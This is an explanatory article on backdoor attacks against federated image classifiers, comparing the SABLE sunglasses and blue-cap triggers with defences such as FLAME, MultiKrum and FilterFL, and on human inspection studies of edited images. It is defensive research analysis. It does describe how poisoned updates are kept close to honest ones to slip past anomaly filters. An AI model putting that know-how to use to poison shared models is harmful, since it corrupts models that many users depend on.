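# Detecting semantic backdoors in federated learning by human inspection and by feature-space anomaly detection

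## Federated training, hidden triggers, and who can inspect what

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners, such as phone users, hospitals or banks. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back the changed copy, and a central computer merges the copies into a shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They designed it with phones in mind, because users' photos and typed text are useful for training but often too private to upload.

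Since only the owner sees the data, a dishonest owner can train its copy of the model to follow a hidden rule, called a backdoor, such as that anyone wearing sunglasses has black hair. Merging the copies can then carry that rule into the shared model. To look for a backdoor, people can inspect images and labels for signs of tampering, or software can search the numbers a model computes internally for examples or models that differ from the rest. When an ordinary object triggers the rule, the image looks normal, and it is unsettled whether either check works. A more basic question is which party can run each check.

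### One round of federated averaging

The literature calls the participants clients and the coordinating computer the server. The shared model, or global model, is a long list of numbers (its parameters), and each round of training changes them in four steps:

1. The server picks a random subset $S_t$ of the clients and sends each of them the current global model, with parameters $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client $k$ starts from $w_t$ and trains on its own $n_k$ examples, usually making several passes over them in small batches.
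3. The client returns its new parameters $w_{t+1}^k$, or equivalently the difference $w_{t+1}^k - w_t$, which is its update.
4. The server takes an average, giving more weight to clients with more data, and begins the next round from the result:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

This rule is called federated averaging, or FedAvg. In a simple example, the model has a single parameter, currently 2.0, and three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 images. After local training they return 2.6, 2.2 and 1.9. The server computes 0.1 × 2.6 + 0.3 × 2.2 + 0.6 × 1.9 = 2.06. The client with 100 images raised its parameter by 0.6, but its weight of 0.1 reduces its contribution to the update to 0.06.

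The server trusts the parameters and dataset size that each client reports. If the smallest client claims 9,100 images instead of 100, its weight rises from 0.1 to 0.91 and the new global value becomes 2.55. For this reason, *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) follows several earlier works in giving every client the same weight, which yields 2.23 in the example. Equal weights prevent a client from gaining influence by lying about its dataset size, but they don't prevent it from sending manipulated parameters, and the server cannot reconstruct the training that produced them.

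Clients' data also differ considerably because each set reflects one user's habits, so unusual updates are common and are poor evidence of an attack. In the applications that McMahan and colleagues describe, labels come from users' behaviour, such as the next word they type or whether they delete or share a photo, so no annotator looks at an image alongside its label.

### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

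A trigger is the feature of an input that sets off a backdoor, and the target class is the label the attacker wants the model to give those inputs. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) attack a model that sorts face photographs by hair colour. Their attack, SABLE, uses sunglasses as the trigger and black hair as the target class.

To plant a backdoor, an attacker mixes poisoned examples into the training data of the clients it controls. In dirty-label poisoning, the label is visibly wrong, as when an image of a grey-haired person in sunglasses is labelled "black hair". In clean-label poisoning, the label is correct, so the attacker has to hide the malicious signal in the image itself. Clean labels matter where someone may inspect the data. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, a 2023 survey by Nguyen, Tuan and colleagues, points out that attackers in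 federated learning don't face this constraint and can use any label they like.

Two percentages describe the outcome:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{\text{ordinary test inputs classified correctly}}{\text{all ordinary test inputs}}$$

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{triggered test inputs assigned to the target class}}{\text{all triggered test inputs}}$$

Suppose a hair-colour model classifies 860 of 1,000 ordinary photographs correctly but labels the hair black in 160 of 200 photographs of people in sunglasses whose hair is another colour. Its clean accuracy is 86% and the attack success rate is 80%. A successful attacker keeps both high. A defender who does not know the trigger can measure only clean accuracy, which a competent attack barely changes.

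### Four kinds of trigger

In an artificial-patch attack, the attacker stamps a fixed pattern, such as a few bright pixels in a corner, onto training images and changes their labels. To use the backdoor later, the attacker has to stamp the same pattern onto the input. Most research on backdoors in federated learning has used such triggers. Herath and colleagues argue that this makes defences look more effective than they are, because a patch is unrelated to the rest of the image and easier to isolate.

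**Natural attributes.** *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first semantic backdoors in federated learning. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the researchers found 30 green cars, 21 cars with racing stripes and 12 cars in front of vertically striped walls. For each feature, they gave the attacker all but three of the matching photographs, kept those three for testing, and trained the attacker's model to classify such cars as birds. There were 100 clients, ten of them active in each round. A single dishonest client, active in one round, immediately raised the attack success rate to almost 100%, after which it slowly fell. The success rates were measured on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of the three test photographs, so they rest on little independent data. The backdoor for striped walls worked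 better than the one for green cars. The researchers guess that green cars are more like the images honest clients already hold, so honest training overwrites that backdoor sooner. These triggers occur naturally, so nobody has to edit an image, and any user who photographs a green car can set off the backdoor without the attacker's involvement.

**Objects edited into an image.** The attacker's data may contain too few images with a suitable attribute, or none. Herath and colleagues therefore start from ordinary photographs and give an image-editing model a written instruction such as "add black sunglasses to this person". For a second task, recognising traffic signs, they add a small blue cap above a stop sign. The edit follows the shape and shading of the face or sign, whereas a patch would lie on top of it. The edited images are supposed to be in-distribution, meaning of a kind that occurs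 in the ordinary data for the task, and visually plausible, meaning that a person would take them for genuine, unremarkable photographs. Both claims are testable, and the second is about human perception.

**Rare edge cases.** In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) built backdoors from inputs that belong to the task but rarely occur. They labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which CIFAR-10 lacks, as "truck", and handwritten sevens from old Swedish church records as "1". Formally, a set of examples is a $p$-edge-case set if every input $x$ in it has probability $P(x) \le p$ for some small $p > 0$. They exclude $p = 0$ because inputs wholly outside the data's distribution are easier to detect. Honest clients rarely hold edge-case inputs, so their training seldom corrects the backdoor. When honest clients did hold some edge-case pictures, correctly labelled,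 the attack weakened in all five tasks tested, but it stayed fairly strong even when honest clients had half of the pictures.

The boundaries between these kinds are not sharp. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count as semantic both a car colour that anyone may encounter and "a special hat or glasses that only the attacker has". Neither requires digital editing when the model is used, but the second triggers the backdoor only when the attacker arranges it. *Identifying Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Anomaly Detection* (Mi, Sun and colleagues, 2022) adds a case with no general trigger, in which the model learns wrong answers only for one fixed collection of images.

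### Two meanings of "semantic"

A semantic trigger is, broadly, a meaningful object or attribute rather than an artificial pattern. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) uses the term for triggers that exploit natural features of the input, again with green cars as the example. Beyond this broad sense, usage varies in ways that matter for detection.

Herath and colleagues require a semantic trigger to be in-distribution. A face with sunglasses is still a face, so a hair-colour model should handle it. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the opposite definition, in which backdoor inputs are natural images from outside the task's data. The attacker trains on $D \cup B$, where $D$ is a clean dataset and every example in $B$ carries the target label. The examples in $B$ come from a distribution the attacker chooses, preferably with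 little or no overlap with $D$. A hair-colour model that classified photographs of a particular church as "black" would fit this definition.

Backdoor images are easier for a person to spot in one of the two training sets than in the other. A church stands out among portraits whatever its label, but a portrait with sunglasses looks ordinary, and the only visible oddity may be a label that doesn't match the hair. Likewise, a detector tuned to find inputs unlike the task's data is well suited to flagging the church but might not flag the sunglasses. A method's success against one kind of semantic backdoor is therefore weak evidence that it would work against the other.

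Researchers disagree about terms even when they discuss the same images. Wang and colleagues describe their Southwest planes as in-distribution data that happen to be missing from the dataset, whereas the 2023 survey classifies the same planes as out-of-distribution. The survey also reserves "semantic" for attacks that change only an image's label and leave the image untouched. Read strictly, this would exclude the edited sunglasses, although a person can trigger the backdoor by wearing a real pair. Readers therefore need to check which trigger images a paper used when it reports detecting semantic backdoors.

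### Features: what software can look at inside a model

Each layer of an image classifier transforms the numbers it receives, and the last layer outputs a score for each class. The numbers entering that final layer are the input's features, also called activations. ResNet-18, a common image network, produces 512 of them per image, so each image becomes a point in a 512-dimensional space, and images that the network treats alike lie close together. Many detectors rely on latent separability, the assumption that among all the examples labelled "black hair", the poisoned ones form a separate group from the genuine ones because the network recognises them by the sunglasses and not by the hair. Testing this on training data requires both the model and the images, and a federated learning server has only the model. The server can still run its own images, called a probe set, through the model and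 observe their features, but a probe set without sunglasses may show nothing unusual.

### Averaging with suspicion

The server does not have the training images, but it can study the updates that clients send back. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no rule that combines updates linearly, including plain averaging, tolerates even one participant who sends arbitrary values. Suppose five clients with equal weights return 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 12 for some parameter. The mean is 4.04, almost twice the four honest clients' mean of 2.05. Bagdasaryan and colleagues exploited this weakness by multiplying a single poisoned model's update by a factor large enough to survive the dilution from averaging.

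Robust aggregation rules combine updates but discard or limit those far from the rest. Three of these rules recur in tests of semantic backdoors.

- *Trimmed Mean* handles each parameter separately. It drops a fixed fraction of the largest and of the smallest values and averages what remains. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) worked out its error rates along with those of the coordinate-wise median, and *Communication-efficient Byzantine-robust distributed learning with statistical guarantee* (2021) gives both definitions in compact form. With one value dropped at each end, the five clients above yield 2.1.
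- *MultiKrum* compares whole updates. With $n$ clients, of whom at most $f$ are dishonest, each update receives a score, the average squared distance to its $n-f$ nearest updates (counting itself). The server averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. Plain Krum is the case $m = 1$. In the example, with $f = 1$ and $m = 4$, the score of the value 12 is about 73.5 and every other score is below 0.04, so MultiKrum drops the 12 and returns 2.05.
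- *FLAME*, the system of Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, groups the returned models by the direction in which their parameters point and removes those that fall outside the main group. It then shrinks overlong updates and adds random noise to the average, to wash out whatever the filter missed.

All of these defenses look for updates that differ from the rest, so an attacker can evade them by keeping its update close to the others. If the dishonest client had sent 2.15 instead of 12, Trimmed Mean and MultiKrum would both have kept its value and thrown out an honest client's. A backdoor spread across millions of parameters can consist of many such small shifts. In the FLAME paper, Nguyen and colleagues write that nobody can guarantee the detection of every backdoored model, because the attacker controls both the direction and the size of its update. They designed their filter to catch only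 the models with the greatest effect.

Nor do the mathematical guarantees rule out a backdoor. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, nine years after its invention. Their measure of robustness is the worst-case ratio

$$\kappa^\star = \sup \frac{\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2}$$

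where $F$ is the aggregation rule, $S$ is the set of honest clients and $\bar{x}_S$ is their average. The numerator is the squared distance between the server's result and the honest average, and the denominator is how much the honest clients differ among themselves. For ten clients, two of them dishonest, the authors' bounds put MultiKrum's $\kappa^\star$ (with $m = 8$) somewhere between 1.3 and 4.4. No rule of any kind could get below one third. So the guarantee is that the result stays near the honest average, and "near" stretches as the honest clients' data become more varied. Whether a model at that distance calls people in sunglasses black-haired is a separate matter on which the theorem is silent.

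Stricter filtering can also hurt honest clients. Wang and colleagues gave Southwest pictures to the attacker and to ten honest clients and recorded whose updates the server accepted. Krum never accepted an update from any of the eleven. MultiKrum occasionally accepted one when several honest clients with such pictures took part in the same round. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reported in 2018 that median-based aggregation cut a word-prediction model's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% with no attacker present. These rules are still the usual benchmark, and the sunglasses backdoor of 2026 survived each one tested, though with varying strength.

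### Secure aggregation hides the individual updates

Everything in the preceding section assumes that the server can read each client's update. Many designs prevent this because updates leak information about clients' data. In a simple example from McMahan and colleagues, a language model treats text as a bag of words, and the non-zero entries of an update reveal exactly which words the user typed.

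Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates and nothing more about any one of them. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) describes the mechanism. Every pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients hold the values 12, 30 and 7, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100. The pairs draw 40 (first and second client), 25 (first and third) and 81 (second and third). The first client sends 12 + 40 + 25 = 77. The second sends 30 − 40 + 81 = 71. The third sends 7 − 25 − 81, which wraps around to 1. Each message alone looks random, but 77 + 71 + 1 = 149 wraps around to 49, the true sum. Clients also give one another encrypted shares of their secrets, so that the sum can be recovered if someone drops out partway through. According to *Federated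 Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019), the protocol tolerates the loss of up to a third of the devices and less than doubles the communication.

Federated averaging works unchanged under secure aggregation because it needs only the sum of the clients' updates. Trimmed Mean, MultiKrum and FLAME do not, because they have to sort, compare or cluster individual updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues pointed out that secure aggregation provably prevents the server from detecting a malicious model or tracing who sent it, and in 2018 they called securely combining anomaly detection and aggregation a difficult open problem. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), which describes Google's production system, notes that the server's computation grows with the square of the number of users, which limits each secure sum to a few hundred devices. Larger rounds use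 several sums, which a server could in principle compare, but a single client's update would be hard to detect in a sum of hundreds.

### Who can see what

| Party | What it can see | What stays hidden from it | Checks it can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server, without secure aggregation | Every client's update; the global model; any test images of its own | All clients' training images and labels | Robust aggregation; comparing clients' models on a probe set; testing the global model |
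| Server, with secure aggregation | The sum of the updates; the global model; its own test images | Individual updates; all training images and labels | Testing the global model |
| Honest client | Its own data; the global model in each round it joins | Other clients' data and updates | Inspecting its own data; testing the global model on them |
| Attacker | The poisoned images and labels; the global model; often the server's defence | Honest clients' data | Rehearsing any known check before sending an update |
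| Deployer (whoever runs the finished model) | Live inputs and the model's answers; the model itself, if it runs its own copy | The training data; normally the updates | Screening live inputs; asking people to review suspicious ones |
| Outside auditor | The finished model; any data and training details that it can demand | Clients' private data; the attacker's trigger | Searching the model for backdoors; comparing it with reference models |

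In the standard protocol, no honest party sees the poisoned images during training, because the attacker creates them, trains on them and sends only model updates. In the experiments of Herath and colleagues, the people who looked at poisoned images were on the attacking side, and they discarded edits with distorted faces or inconsistent lighting before training began. A finding about whether people can recognise such images therefore does not by itself describe a safeguard in federated learning, since someone would first have to obtain the images. That might happen when clients agree to submit samples for review, when an honest client's own collection came from a contaminated source, or when an investigator seizes a device after an incident. Clustering the features of training examples also requires access to those examples.

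Honest clients can detect more than their row in the table may suggest, because they receive the global model and hold real data. In BaFFle, a defence described in the 2023 survey, selected clients run the new global model on their private data and tell the server if its errors per class have shifted suspiciously. The server can then reject that round's model. BaFFle works under secure aggregation, but it requires some client's data to contain the trigger. Common triggers such as sunglasses therefore have a drawback for the attacker, because some honest clients probably have correctly labelled pictures of people wearing them. Those pictures could expose the backdoor and, through honest training, also weaken it. Honest clients' data does not help in this way when the trigger is a rare plane or a hat that only the attacker owns.

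What an outside auditor can inspect depends on what it can demand. Berta and colleagues imagine a consumer protection authority that orders a model from a training company and compares it with its own reference models. The authority supplies the clean training data and knows the training recipe. In a federation, nobody holds the clean data in one place, so this method would need some substitute for it. Auditing also faces a theoretical limit. Wang and colleagues showed that deciding whether a network agrees with the correct labelling on every possible input is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases. This worst-case result leaves open whether an auditor could find a trigger as simple as sunglasses. The auditor would also have to repeat the audit wherever clients keep updating the model after release, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues expect them to.

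The deployer is often the first honest party to see a triggered image, once the model is in use. By then, the wrong label that could have revealed the attack is gone. The deployer sees only a photograph of someone in sunglasses and the model's answer, "black hair", which looks like an ordinary mistake because the model is wrong on one photograph in seven anyway.

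## A tested example: sunglasses that change a hair-colour label

Herath and colleagues tested SABLE in simulated federations of eight clients, two of them malicious. They reported clean accuracy with every attack success rate, under plain averaging and four defences, so the sunglasses backdoor is a good case for judging other checks.

The face task uses 8,000 photographs from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity portraits, and the model classifies hair as black, blond, brown or grey. Each client holds 1,000 images with a skewed mix of hair colours, and every client takes part in every round. For each malicious client, the researchers edited sunglasses into 300 portraits, labelled the results "black hair" and kept the unedited originals alongside them. The second task uses 4,000 images from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), 500 per client. Each malicious client has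 100 images of stop signs with a small blue cap above the plate, all labelled as a sign that regulates priority, such as a yield sign.

Two malicious clients in eight is a large share. It might be realistic for a consortium of hospitals, where it means two dishonest members, but it is much less realistic for a network of millions of phones. In a separate test with ten clients, the success rate rose steadily as the malicious share went from 10% to 40%. At 40% it reached 100% under FedAvg, Trimmed Mean and MultiKrum.

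### The attack and its simpler rival

A malicious client in SABLE trains its model to classify ordinary images correctly and assign the target class to triggered ones, while keeping the model's parameters close to those of the global model so that the update does not stand out. Another loss term pushes apart the features of each edited image and its original.

The comparison attack uses the same edited images and wrong labels as SABLE but only the first two of its training aims, so any difference between the two attacks comes from SABLE's extra aims. Herath and colleagues call the comparison attack "Bagdasaryan-style", although it omits the multiplication that accounted for much of the 2018 attack's effectiveness. The results include no corner-patch attack, so the argument that patches make defences look too strong depends on comparing these figures with those in other papers.

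| Task and network | Aggregation rule | Honest clients only: accuracy | Simple attack: accuracy / success | SABLE: accuracy / success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ResNet-18 | FedAvg | 86.0 | 85.2 / 77.2 | 84.5 / 81.3 |
| | Trimmed Mean | 85.5 | 87.5 / 80.0 | 85.1 / 86.5 |
| | MultiKrum | 87.5 | 89.9 / 52.1 | 79.5 / 84.5 |
| | FLAME | 85.7 | 81.2 / 59.3 | 83.7 / 59.8 |
| | FilterFL | 85.9 | 86.3 / 62.1 | 82.6 / 87.8 |
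| Faces, VGG-16 | FedAvg | 84.3 | 87.0 / 91.6 | 87.0 / 91.7 |
| | Trimmed Mean | 83.0 | 80.5 / 84.7 | 80.5 / 83.6 |
| | MultiKrum | 81.6 | 79.4 / 79.1 | 80.9 / 94.5 |
| | FLAME | 81.2 | 81.3 / 70.3 | 79.5 / 80.2 |
| | FilterFL | 84.5 | 91.3 / 57.6 | 90.8 / 78.1 |
| Signs, VGG-16 | FedAvg | 96.8 | 94.5 / 96.6 | 97.4 / 100.0 |
| | Trimmed Mean | 96.1 | 97.1 / 97.8 | 96.6 / 99.4 |
| | MultiKrum | 96.3 | 96.7 / 63.4 | 92.5 / 98.4 |
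| | FLAME | 94.0 | 96.6 / 98.8 | 96.7 / 99.4 |
| | FilterFL | 78.9 | 73.8 / 89.8 | 72.9 / 90.0 |

All figures are percentages, averaged over the last ten rounds of several runs. VGG-16 is an older and larger image network than ResNet-18. The success rates on faces mostly have standard deviations of 2 to 10 points, so differences of a few points mean little.

Under plain averaging and Trimmed Mean, the simple attack succeeds at least 77% of the time, and SABLE improves on it only slightly. SABLE's extra objectives help most under MultiKrum, where they raise success from 52.1% to 84.5% on ResNet-18 and from 63.4% to 98.4% on traffic signs. This fits SABLE's goal of keeping its updates from standing out.

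MultiKrum may help an attacker whose updates it accepts. In the ten-client test, SABLE did better under MultiKrum than under plain averaging when few clients were malicious. Nguyen and colleagues described the likely mechanism in the FLAME paper, where they noted that discarding honest updates while keeping poisoned ones increases the poisoned share. If a server with eight clients discards two honest updates and keeps both malicious ones, the malicious share rises from 25% to 33%. In their experiment on CIFAR-10, Krum raised one attack's success rate from 81.9% to 100%.

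SABLE's successful attack on ResNet-18 under MultiKrum reduced clean accuracy to 79.5%, compared with 87.5% when only the six honest clients trained. A server with labelled test photographs could notice an eight-point loss if it had a good idea of what accuracy to expect, but it could not measure the 87.5% baseline because it cannot rerun training without clients it has not identified. The corresponding loss on VGG-16 was under one point, so accuracy is an unreliable sign of an attack. The baseline is also imperfect, because training with only honest clients means training on less data. In several comparisons the attacked model is more accurate than the baseline, which Herath and colleagues attribute to the clean images that malicious clients contribute.

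Training time is another possible clue. On identical hardware, a malicious client took 1.3 to 2.7 times as long as an honest one for each pass over its data. But clients in most federations have different hardware, and an attacker can use a faster machine.

### Why FLAME let six in ten through

FLAME gave the lowest success rate for SABLE on ResNet-18. It held both SABLE and the simple attack near 60%, so the stealthier training did not help the attacker there. On VGG-16, SABLE's success rate was ten points higher, but the simple attack's standard deviation was 15 points. On traffic signs, FLAME made almost no difference.

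A backdoor that works six times in ten is still useful to an attacker, and that success rate is far higher than FLAME's designers, Nguyen and colleagues, reported. In their 2021 experiments, FLAME cut the success rate of a CIFAR-10 backdoor from 81.9% to 0%, and that of Wang and colleagues' edge-case backdoor from 42.8% to 4.0%.

FLAME also did well in a later retest, as long as most clients were honest. *FL-PLAS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 30 of them active in each round, and had the malicious ones label green cars as birds. FLAME and Krum both identified malicious models well when fewer than 40% of clients were malicious, but less well above that. With 90% malicious, the backdoor succeeded 61% of the time under FLAME, compared with 46% under plain averaging.

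Only 25% of the clients in the sunglasses federation were malicious, so on that evidence FLAME should have stopped the attack. The naturalness of the trigger is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because green cars are natural too. SABLE's stealthy training is also unlikely to fully explain the result, because the simple attack did equally well on ResNet-18. The size of the federation may matter, because FLAME looks for a dense group among the updates and had only eight to examine.

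Differences between clients' data may matter as well. *Protect Federated Learning Against Backdoor Attacks via Data-Free Trigger Generation* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested FLAME on CIFAR-10 against a conventional backdoor, with 10% of clients malicious. The backdoor's success rate was 10.9% when all clients had similar data and 93.8% when their data were moderately uneven. The 60% for sunglasses may therefore be due as much to the federation's small size and skewed data as to the trigger.

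Two other defences limited the green-car backdoor's success even when 90% of clients were malicious. FLTrust, which compares each client's update with one that the server computes from a small clean dataset, here 100 images, reduced the attack success rate to 1%. In FL-PLAS, the defence that Zhang and colleagues propose, each client keeps its final classification layer private and shares only the rest of the model. The attack success rate there was 0.4%. With the same share of malicious clients, the edge-case aircraft backdoor had a success rate of 85% against FLTrust and 47% against FL-PLAS. The SABLE experiments included neither defence. FLTrust in particular would be worth trying, because testing the model on the server requires some clean images anyway.

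### FilterFL and triggers that move

FilterFL, which began as the 2023 proposal by Yang and colleagues, tries to reconstruct the trigger without seeing any client's data. It relies on two assumptions: that a model learns a trigger faster than ordinary content, and that a trigger changes the model's answer more strongly than ordinary content does. Each round has three steps:

1. The server averages all the returned models and compares the result with the previous global model. It trains an image generator to produce, for each class, a picture that the old model cannot place but the new model confidently assigns to that class. These pictures capture what the model has just learned.
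2. The server trains the generator to find pictures that pull the first set into a single class when it overlays them. A trigger can do this, and ordinary class features mostly cannot.
3. The server runs the resulting pictures through each client's model. It discards any model that assigns one of them to the suspected class with a confidence above 0.5, and averages the remaining models.

On GTSRB, the method reduced the success rate from 99.6% to 0.14% and left clean accuracy at 95.5%. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2025) write in *FilterFL* that it defends against almost all existing types of backdoor attack. The attacks in the 2023 version included DBA, which splits a trigger among several clients, and Neurotoxin, which hides the backdoor in parameters that change little in training. None of them used a trigger described as semantic.

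With the blue cap, SABLE succeeded 90.0% of the time under FilterFL. This result is a poor test of the method because something in this implementation harmed the model even with no attacker present. Accuracy on signs was then only 78.9%, compared with 94% or more under the other rules. Yang and colleagues saw similar damage when they skipped the second step. Accuracy on signs fell to 85.5% when clients had similar data and to 71.2% when the data were slightly uneven. They blamed the drop to 85.5% on the filter wrongly excluding honest models. Image size may also have contributed, since their generator had to produce images 32 pixels wide and the SABLE experiments used images 224 pixels wide.

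The face results are better evidence. In those tests, FilterFL reduced honest clients' accuracy only slightly, and SABLE still succeeded 87.8% of the time on ResNet-18 and 78.1% on VGG-16. The reason may be FilterFL's second step, which lays one fixed picture over many others. This imitates a stamped patch, but sunglasses change position, size and angle with the face, so a single overlay may not reproduce their effect. FilterFL held the simple attack to about 60% success on both networks, which suggests that it catches some sunglasses backdoors when the attacker doesn't try to hide them.

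### The colour of the trigger

In the June follow-up *Color Matters*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) varied the accessory's colour and kept the rest of the procedure fixed. They used ten clients, two of them malicious, and edited black or white sunglasses or face masks into the photographs. Each malicious client held 300 triggered images, their 300 originals and 400 other clean photographs. One set of attacks made the model label black hair as blond, and the other did the reverse.

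| Trigger | True hair colour → target class | Simple attack, no defence: black / white trigger | SABLE against MultiKrum: black / white trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | Black → blond | 84.7 / 91.7 | 71.8 / 86.1 |
| Mask | Blond → black | 99.9 / 91.3 | 99.8 / 95.5 |
| Sunglasses | Black → blond | 87.9 / 94.1 | 90.1 / 96.9 |
| Sunglasses | Blond → black | 96.6 / 93.0 | 97.7 / 94.9 |

The colour nearer the target class had the higher success rate in all eight comparisons. The researchers put the gain at roughly 3 to 7 points, but the gaps in their results range from 2.8 to 14.3. The largest gap is for black masks under MultiKrum, where the success rate had a standard deviation of 35 points, so the exact size of that gap is unreliable.

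The original face experiment paired black sunglasses with black hair, which favours the attacker. The advantage is modest, since white sunglasses with the same target still succeeded 94.9% of the time under MultiKrum. Still, a defender who tests a defence on one version of a trigger may underestimate another. The pattern also suggests that the model uses a dark accessory as weak evidence of dark hair. An honestly trained model might do the same, and would then mislabel some people in black sunglasses as black-haired without any backdoor. The SABLE results include accuracy for honest-only training but not this error rate, so they do not show how much of the 80% or so is ordinary error.

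### A rerun with correct labels

An outside experiment by Feng and Stiller (2026), reported in *CACTUS*, helps with that question. It included SABLE as one of five comparison attacks in a decentralised federation, where ten clients, three of them malicious, exchanged models directly without a server. The task was again to recognise four hair colours with ResNet-18, and the trigger was again sunglasses edited into CelebA portraits.

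SABLE's success rate averaged 4.9% across nine aggregation rules and never exceeded 11.6%. Under plain averaging it was 4.3%, compared with the 81.3% that Herath and colleagues had measured.

The labels are probably the main reason. Feng and Stiller studied triggers that leave the correct label in place, so they added sunglasses only to people who really had black hair. None of these images shows a blond person in sunglasses labelled "black hair". Hair colour alone is enough to predict every label, so training does little to make the model rely on the sunglasses. The shorter training (20 rounds, against 200 in the colour study) and the similarity of the clients' data may also have contributed. Feng and Stiller's own attack, CACTUS, is designed for correct labels but still averaged only 20.3% on faces, with a peak of 45.8% when clients combined models by taking the median.

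The rerun therefore does not refute the original figures, but it suggests that SABLE depends heavily on wrong labels, which a person with access to the data could check. In the rerun, four of the five comparison attacks averaged between 3.9% and 6.4% on faces, which is probably close to the missing figure for how often a clean model calls such people black-haired. If the same holds in the original federation, ordinary mistakes account for only a small part of SABLE's success.

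### Plausible, or merely possible?

Herath and colleagues did not test their claims that the triggers are visually plausible and in-distribution. Nobody inspected the images apart from the team's own removal of bad edits, and the team did not measure how far the edited photographs differ from ordinary CelebA portraits or GTSRB signs. They plotted the features of triggered images to illustrate the attack, but did not test whether an activation-based detector would flag those images.

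The same editing process produced the triggered test images and the training images, although from different original photographs. The success rates therefore apply to sunglasses drawn by an image editor. A network could have learned to recognise traces of the editing as well as the sunglasses, in which case a real pair would work less reliably. Testing the finished model on photographs of people wearing real sunglasses would settle this. Herath and colleagues list fully physical triggers as future work.

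Sunglasses are easy to accept as plausible even without a study, but a blue cap on a stop sign is harder to defend. The researchers reason that someone could attach such an object to a real sign, but that doesn't make the scene common enough to pass without notice. A reviewer might well accept the photograph as genuine, perhaps as a prank, and still set it aside as odd, especially if the same client had submitted a hundred like it.

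The cap is therefore closer to a rare edge case than to sunglasses, and honest clients' training would do little to correct the backdoor. This may partly explain why SABLE reached at least 98% on signs under every rule except FilterFL. It also makes the sign results weak evidence about everyday triggers.

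## Asking people to pick out altered images

Human inspection studies are a standard way to test whether people take edited photographs such as SABLE's for genuine ones. Participants look at a mix of altered and untouched images and try to tell them apart. Several teams have run these studies on images from their own backdoor attacks. Each team wanted its images to pass, so the exact task it gave participants matters.

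### How a study works

A typical study mixes equal numbers of altered and genuine images, and participants judge them one by one. The researchers usually explain the attack first, so the results apply to reviewers who expect tampering, not to casual viewers.

The usual measure is the fooling rate, the share of images that participants misjudge. Participants can make two kinds of error, so there are two rates:

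$$\text{fooling rate on altered images} = \frac{\text{altered images called genuine}}{\text{all altered images}}$$

$$\text{fooling rate on genuine images} = \frac{\text{genuine images called altered}}{\text{all genuine images}}$$

With equal numbers of altered and genuine images, the overall fooling rate is the average of the rates on the two kinds. Suppose a participant sees no difference and calls any image altered with probability $q$. The participant is then wrong about a share $1-q$ of the altered images and a share $q$ of the genuine ones, so the overall rate is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-q+q) = 50\%$ for any $q$. Guessing gives no fixed rate on altered images alone, because a participant who calls every image genuine is fooled by 100% of them.

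### Warped traffic signs

In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) ran a study that others later copied. Their attack bends the whole image slightly, in the same smooth pattern each time, and the model learns to react to this bend rather than to an added object. Nguyen and Tran reason that people are good at spotting something that doesn't belong in a picture but bad at noticing small changes of shape.

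One study mixed 25 traffic sign images from GTSRB with a warped copy of each. Forty people learned how the attack works and then judged whether each of the 50 images was genuine, giving 2,000 answers. They were wrong 28.0% of the time overall, 38.6% on warped signs and 17.4% on genuine ones. For four older attacks, which add visible content such as a patch or stripes, the overall error rates were 7.7% or less.

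Participants flagged 61.4% of the warped signs and only 17.4% of the genuine ones. Nguyen and Tran describe the 38.6% of warped signs that participants missed as not far from the 50% of random selection, which understates how well they did. Some signs were easy to catch, such as a round sign that was not quite round and another sign with a slightly curved edge.

### Harnesses drawn onto dogs

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one behind the edge-case planes, tested something much closer to the sunglasses in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*. Their attack, VSSC, uses an image-editing model to add everyday objects to photographs as triggers, such as a harness on a dog. The researchers mixed ten photographs with an edited-in harness and ten of dogs wearing a real one, because people could easily have told dogs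 with a harness from dogs without one.

Forty briefed participants gave 800 answers. They called 44.0% of the photographs with real harnesses poisoned, and 41.5% of the edited photographs, in which the harness was drawn. They missed the other 58.5% of the edited photographs, so their average error rate was 51.3%.

How precise is 51.3%? If all 800 answers were independent, the standard error would be

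$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5125 \times 0.4875}{800}} \approx 0.018$$

and the 95% interval would run from about 48% to 55%. But each person gave 20 answers, and a sharp-eyed person is right more often on all of them. The images are a further source of dependence, because 40 people apparently judged the same 20 photographs and some photographs are simply harder than others. That effect can be large. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), the share of people who recognised an AI-generated image ranged from 32% to 99% depending on the image.

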